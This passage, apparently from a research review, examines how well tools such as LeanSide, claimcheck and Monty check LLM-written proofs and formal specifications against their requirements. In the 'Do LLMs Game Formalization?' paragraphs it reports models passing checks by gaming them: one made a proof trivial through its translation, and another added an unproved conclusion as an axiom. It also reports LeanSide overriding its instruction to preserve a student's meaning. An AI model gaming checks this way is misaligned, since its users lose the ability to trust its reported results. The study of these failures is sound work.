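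Across the five models, 90.6% of the free-form answers gave the right verdict, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of the first proofs. Feedback raised this to 79.7%. The gap between verdicts and proofs overstates how often the reasoning was bad, because the checker couldn't parse 170 of the 436 rejected proofs. An accepted proof could also still be wrong. The solver mostly worked with 16-bit numbers and followed loops for a limited number of passes, so it could miss a failure that needs larger numbers or more passes.

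When judging individual claims, the models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time, but most of the claims were true. They accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver refuted. A model's own check can therefore help find errors but can't replace the solver.

### Reading an ambiguous step

In the equivalence study, the models wrote their proofs directly in a formal notation. Most explanations are in prose, and a system that checks prose has to interpret each sentence. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for proofs by university students in a linear algebra course. A model translates each step into Lean, and Lean checks it. The system then translates the Lean version back into English without using the student's text, so the student can see how the system interpreted the step.

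LeanSide looks for three kinds of ambiguity:

- It may be unclear what a word or symbol refers to.
- A sentence may either claim something that needs proof or only set something up, such as a new variable.
- It may be unclear which earlier statements a conclusion depends on.

One student used "Hence" twice in the same step, and the first "Hence" referred to an earlier part of the proof instead of the sentence just before it. The student noticed the ambiguity because LeanSide's version didn't match the intended meaning, and then resolved it. Another student had overlooked the condition that a vector had to be orthogonal to the first eigenvector, noticed this after reading a LeanSide error message, and changed the proof.

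In sessions with 23 students, experts compared LeanSide's judgements with their own on 137 proofs. They counted 1,038 correct steps and 117 incorrect ones. LeanSide rejected 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully. It accepted only one faithfully translated incorrect step, because it treated the step as a fact already given and so never checked it.

These results are good, but explanations of programs may be harder to check. The researchers had prepared a library of small proved facts for the course's problems, and some correct steps still failed because the library didn't cover them. The error messages were weaker. Only 63% of those about individual steps identified the mistake as a human helper would, and many referred to technical details of the Lean proof that the student had never written.

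### When translation changes the argument

The solver or Lean checks the translated step, so the result applies to the original step only if the translation is faithful. Li and colleagues examined 108 of LORIS's translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. Some of the others left out a bound that the proof had already established, which made a valid step look invalid. In others, the model translated the command x = x + 1 as an equation, which no number satisfies. Such errors can slow LORIS down but can't make it accept a wrong invariant, because the verification tool also checks the final invariants against the program itself, a second check that a prose explanation doesn't get.

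Translating a step can also correct a mistake in it. LeanSide changed the meaning of only 2% of the correct steps, but of 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). The most common cause was a small slip, such as a forgotten transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't express the product of such matrices, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted the statement, and this corrected the student's error. The system did this even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning when a step was wrong.

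A model can also correct its argument while writing a new formal proof. When Opus 5.5 had to prove formally that the two graphics programs are equivalent, it dropped its false claim about x and y. Its final proof distinguished the first pixel, the time between pixels and the end of the row, and it passed every check. That is a good reason to trust that the programs are equivalent, but the earlier prose explanation is still unsound.

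A checker can hide an omission even if it translates every word faithfully, depending on which facts it lets a step use. GPT-4's argument for the reordering program, which relied only on the list being sorted, shows how. For a list of three numbers, call the largest M and the other two a and b, in order. With M moved to the front, GPT-4's claim about the last number becomes

(a ≤ b and b ≤ M) ⟹ b ≠ M + a

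A solver would reject this because of the list 0, 5, 5, but would accept it with the added condition a ≥ 1.

LORIS tests whether an implication follows from its own premises, so it would catch the omission unless the translating model added a ≥ 1 to the premises. LeanSide gives every step all the conditions in the problem, so if someone adapted it to this problem, it could accept GPT-4's step even though GPT-4 never said that the numbers are positive.

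A step can be checked with all the problem's conditions supplied, which shows whether the step is true for that problem, or with only the conditions the explanation states, which shows whether the explanation gives a sufficient reason. Both checks are valid, but the second, stricter one is the right one for finding omitted conditions. It will also flag a lot of harmless shorthand.

| Method | Gap between steps | Missing starting condition | Ambiguous step |
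|---|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt | Caught only if the model notices | The model writes the precondition and may leave out or add conditions | Remains in English |
| LORIS | The solver rejects the step | The verification tool checks what the proof assumes when a loop starts | The translating model picks a meaning |
| Equivalence proofs | The checker tests every connection | The proof must start from the given precondition | The formal notation avoids it |
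| LeanSide | Lean rejects the step, unless the system can fill the gap | The system supplies the problem's conditions | The student sees the chosen meaning |

LeanSide shows the reader the translation. This is the most direct protection against an unfaithful translation, but it depends on the reader's attention. The students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations. In 11 rounds of revision, they noticed their own mistake because the system's corrected version differed from what they had written. When they missed an unfaithful translation, it was usually because LeanSide had marked the step green, for verified, and they had moved on to the steps with error messages.

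A step can be translated faithfully and get a green mark even if the writer's reason for it was wrong. One student read the comments in the Lean code and learned that a verified step was true only because both sides of the equation were zero, which was not the reason the student had in mind.

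## Comparing a formal specification with what was asked

A proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong claim. The verifier, a program that checks code against a formal specification, doesn't use the problem statement. If someone left out a condition when turning the problem into a specification, the verifier may accept a proof that doesn't cover it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

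*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. The table compares this specification with a full postcondition, where a is the input and r is the output. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies of each element does.

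| | Weak postcondition | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Order | r[i] ≤ r[j] for all positions i < j | r[i] ≤ r[j] for all positions i < j |
| Contents | No requirement | multiset(r) = multiset(a) |
| Input 3, 1, 2 and output 1, 2, 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Input 3, 1, 2 and output 5, 6 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Input 3, 1, 2 and an empty output | Accepts | Rejects |

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list trivially meets the weak postcondition, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be in the wrong order. A real sorting program also meets it, so a successful proof doesn't reveal that half of the specification is missing. Requiring the output to contain the same set of values as the input, rather than the same multiset, would still be too weak, because 1, 2 would then count as a sorted version of 2, 1, 2.

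Published benchmarks contain such gaps too. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*, which asks models to write programs with proofs. They inspected a random sample of the specifications that a model had translated from one formal language to another, and found a handful that a trivial program could meet. According to Amster and colleagues, a manual check of the benchmark found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the original task.

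### Which omissions survive a proof

Omitting part of a postcondition makes a specification easier to meet, but omitting a precondition makes it harder, because the program must then handle more inputs. If a specification of the reordering problem omitted the condition that the numbers are positive, the accepted program would have to handle the list 0, 5, 5, and no proof of its correctness could succeed. A prose argument isn't checked in this way, which is how GPT-4's explanation came to cover that list.

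A missing precondition can go unnoticed if the program happens to handle the extra inputs safely. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a model that left out the requirement that an array not be empty. This did no harm because the program handles empty arrays safely.

An invented precondition is more dangerous because it excludes inputs the program should handle. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a function must swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. A model's specification ruled out valid inputs such as "+", and its postcondition covered only lower-case letters. The specification still passed the verifier, which also accepts the postcondition `true`, a condition that every possible output satisfies.

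In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) looked for weak specifications in 3,910 small programs that had passed the verifier for Dafny, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. They call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same valid input. Of the 3,910 programs, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 would also pass the verifier.

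The 85% overstates how many specifications are wrong, because some problems have several correct answers. In the reordering problem, [3, 1, 2] and [3, 2, 1] are both right for the input [1, 2, 3], so a faithful specification would allow both and count as weak. A specification that allows only one output can also be wrong, for example if it requires decreasing order when the user wanted increasing order. Someone has to compare the specification with the requirement to tell these cases apart.

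Omitting or loosening a postcondition can greatly change the programs that models write. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, removed or loosened one postcondition in each of 16 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5 write three programs for each task. Of the 48 programs, 42 passed the verifier, but only 14 passed with the full postcondition restored. Some of the 28 that then failed may be correct programs that the verifier couldn't prove. But when the model had the full specification from the start, 44 of its 48 programs passed, so proof difficulty probably explains only a few of the failures.

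### Asking a model to compare the two directly

The obvious check is to ask a model whether the specification agrees with the requirement. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested this on specifications that models had written for 581 Codeforces problems. They ran each specification on the official tests and on inputs from hacks to check that it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex's for 57.8%.

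When GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification, it had often understood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that it could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly. When it judged its own specifications, the model approved 49 of 191 wrong ones, or about a quarter.

A direct comparison can also miss a derived condition when the translation already assumes it. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had models translate short logic problems into Lean and prove the conclusions. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion as the same statement, which made the proof trivial, and a model judge missed the error.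 GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but couldn't finish the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This was easier to detect because the axiom wasn't in GPT-5's original translation.

Amster and colleagues suspect that seeing the requirement biases the model acting as judge. After reading a request for a sorted list, the model already interprets the formal text as being about sorting, so it may overlook that half of the postcondition is missing.

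### How claimcheck works

Their tool, claimcheck, therefore separates reading the specification from judging it:

1. One model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the requirement.
2. A second model compares this translation with the requirement. It doesn't see the formal text. It decides whether the two English texts promise the same thing and, if not, names the difference.

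In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal postcondition is

```
a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

where c is the result. The first model writes that c contains all the elements of a except the last one. The second model reports that the requirement concerns the first element and the translation the last. For the array 4, 7, 2, the specification demands 4, 7 instead of 7, 2. The specification looks right at a glance, since it does remove one element from an end of the array.

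LeanSide also translates back into English, but it leaves the comparison to the student. Claimcheck compares two texts without running any code, unlike round-trip tests on code, which compare how two programs behave.

### Test items with harmless rewrites

To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text. Only the 362 Dafny pairs contain specifications of programs, and they come from 62 textbook programs. The others are mathematical competition problems stated in languages for formal proofs: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

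The unfaithful pairs are altered versions of faithful ones. For the mathematical problems, the researchers made the alterations themselves, for instance by changing a number or negating a statement. The 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs come from an existing collection, CloverBench, and all still pass the verifier. For example, one program is supposed to swap two integers, but one altered specification covers only the case where the first integer is 0, and another requires both integers to be returned unchanged.

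If a test contained only originals and damaged versions, a judge could score well by noticing which texts had been edited, without understanding them. The researchers therefore added 1,029 rewrites that change the wording of the formal text but not its meaning. For example, a rewrite might join two postconditions with "and" in Dafny or add a double negation in Lean. These rewrites make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful items, so a judge that rejects everything that looks edited would get most of the faithful items wrong.

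A rewrite is useful only if it preserves the original's meaning. Dafny or Lean had to prove that each rewrite in its own language was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules that are valid for any statement, such as the rule that "not not P" means P.

### What the two-step check gains

The scores are macro recall, the average of the percentage of faithful items a method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

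| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Single call with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal text | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the single call there gets the same list as claimcheck's judge. Claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than that row. On Dafny, the percentages work out to about 337 of the 362 items correct for claimcheck and about 322 for the single call with the list.

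Most of the two-step method's gain comes from accepting more faithful specifications. The share of unfaithful items caught rose from 92.3% to 94.5% on Dafny, or about four more items, but fell from 95.9% to 88.4% on Lean. These results are weak evidence that the method finds more omitted conditions. Fewer false alarms are still valuable, since the plain single call disputed one in five faithful Dafny specifications and few people would keep using a checker like that.

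The evidence for hiding the requirement from the translating model is stronger. When the model could see it, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of unfaithful items caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. One would expect these drops if the translation had started to echo the requirement.

How much the method helps depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, run without its reasoning mode, claimcheck raised the Lean score from 54.7 to 82.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 with a single call, and its scores with claimcheck were within a point of those from its better-informed single call. Those runs used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the full version might still help a little. Gemini's better-informed single call also beat claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all four languages. Switching to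 a stronger judge, where one is available, would probably help more than adding the second step.

The damaged items are also easier to spot than many real mistakes. Simple negations of the original statement make up 92% of the unfaithful items in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier study that used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand. In that study, back-translation had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for direct comparison. The study used a single older model, DeepSeek-V3, but the mistakes in it were ones a model had actually made.

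### Comparing clause by clause

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use a more detailed comparison. Their tool, Monty, translates English statements about Java methods into assertions, which are formal conditions that a computer can check while the program runs:

1. A model writes five candidate assertions. Monty discards any that don't compile.
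2. Monty runs the method on generated inputs to see which assertions hold. It keeps those that fail, because the fault may be in the code.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English. A model then checks whether every clause of the requirement appears in the translation and whether every clause of the translation comes from the requirement. It gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty drops candidates whose average over eight scores is below 0.6.
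4. If one surviving candidate holds for the code and another doesn't, Monty looks for a case that separates them and asks the user about it.

One requirement is that an element inserted into a list at a valid index must end up at that index. A candidate assertion covered only indices smaller than the length of the list. But inserting at the end is also valid, so a list of three elements, indexed from zero, accepts a new one at index 3. The candidate scored 0.525, and Monty dropped it.

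The two directions catch different faults. Suppose the sorting program is required to return the same numbers in increasing order. Checking the translation for each clause of the requirement would reveal that the weak specification omits "the same numbers". Checking the requirement for each clause of the translation would reveal an invented precondition, such as the one that ruled out "+". However, an invented bound could still pass, because Monty's scoring instructions allow "minor reasonable supplementation", with examples that include explicit bounds and the handling of edge cases.

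Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. The table gives results on their main set of 416 tasks and the two stronger models' results on a subset of 96.

| Model | Tasks | First answer correct | Correct when Monty gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 416 | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 416 | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 90.6% | 92.6% |

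The improvement for Qwen2.5-Coder comes almost entirely from withholding doubtful answers. Monty gave 315 correct answers, only three more than the model's first attempts, but it gave no answer on about 72 tasks. Withholding answers is still useful, because a missing assertion does less harm than a wrong one that someone trusts. Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve, since 87 of its 96 first attempts were right. Monty was right on 88 of the 95 tasks it answered.

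The clause comparison alone is a weak filter. The researchers measured how often a correct candidate scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clause-by-clause comparison scored 0.659, direct comparison without a back-translation 0.622, and a simple back-translation 0.610. Much of Monty's precision therefore probably comes from running the code. The last two figures also fit the earlier Lean study better than they fit claimcheck's results, so it is unclear whether translating back helps in general.

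### When the requirement itself is at fault

Both tools end by comparing English with English, so the check can miss an ambiguity in the requirement. Suppose the requirement is to "output the square of A + B", and the author means A² + B, but the specification requires (A + B)². A model could easily translate the specification as "the output is the square of A + B". The two texts would then match even though the specification is wrong.

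Asking about a concrete case avoids this. People use "positive" to mean either above zero or at least zero, and Monty can find out which is meant by asking what should happen for 0. But it asks only when the code satisfies one reading and violates the other. Such questions came up rarely in the tests, and a program that knew the right answers responded in place of a user.

*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) instead examines clarification before a model writes the specification. One task asks for the average of two integers a and b. Without clarification, a model wrote the postcondition

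a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

If the direction of rounding isn't fixed, the average of 1 and 2 can be either 1 or 2. Once the direction was clarified, the model's specification no longer allowed the unintended answer.

Comparing a requirement with a specification can't reveal a condition that is missing from both. CloverBench includes 60 cases in which someone weakened the two together, but Amster and colleagues left these out because the weakened texts often still agree. A judge may fill in a missing condition from general knowledge, for example that sorting keeps all the elements, but it can't do this for a rule that only one company uses.

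Two formal versions of a specification can share a mistake. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had models write each postcondition twice, once as a definition and once in a form a computer can run, and proved that the two were equivalent. Human reviewers still found the same misunderstanding in both versions for nine of the 300 problems. Lahiri (2024) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what the user wants, because the user has expressed it only informally.

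Silva and colleagues' method needs no English requirement, so it can expose some conditions that nobody wrote down. For the ladder, it produces two answers that the specification allows, 462 and 0. A user who can't read Dafny can still see that 0 is wrong, and then add the missing condition to both the requirement and the specification. This works only for gaps that allow more than one output. If the specification has an invented precondition, the method never tries the inputs that the precondition excludes.
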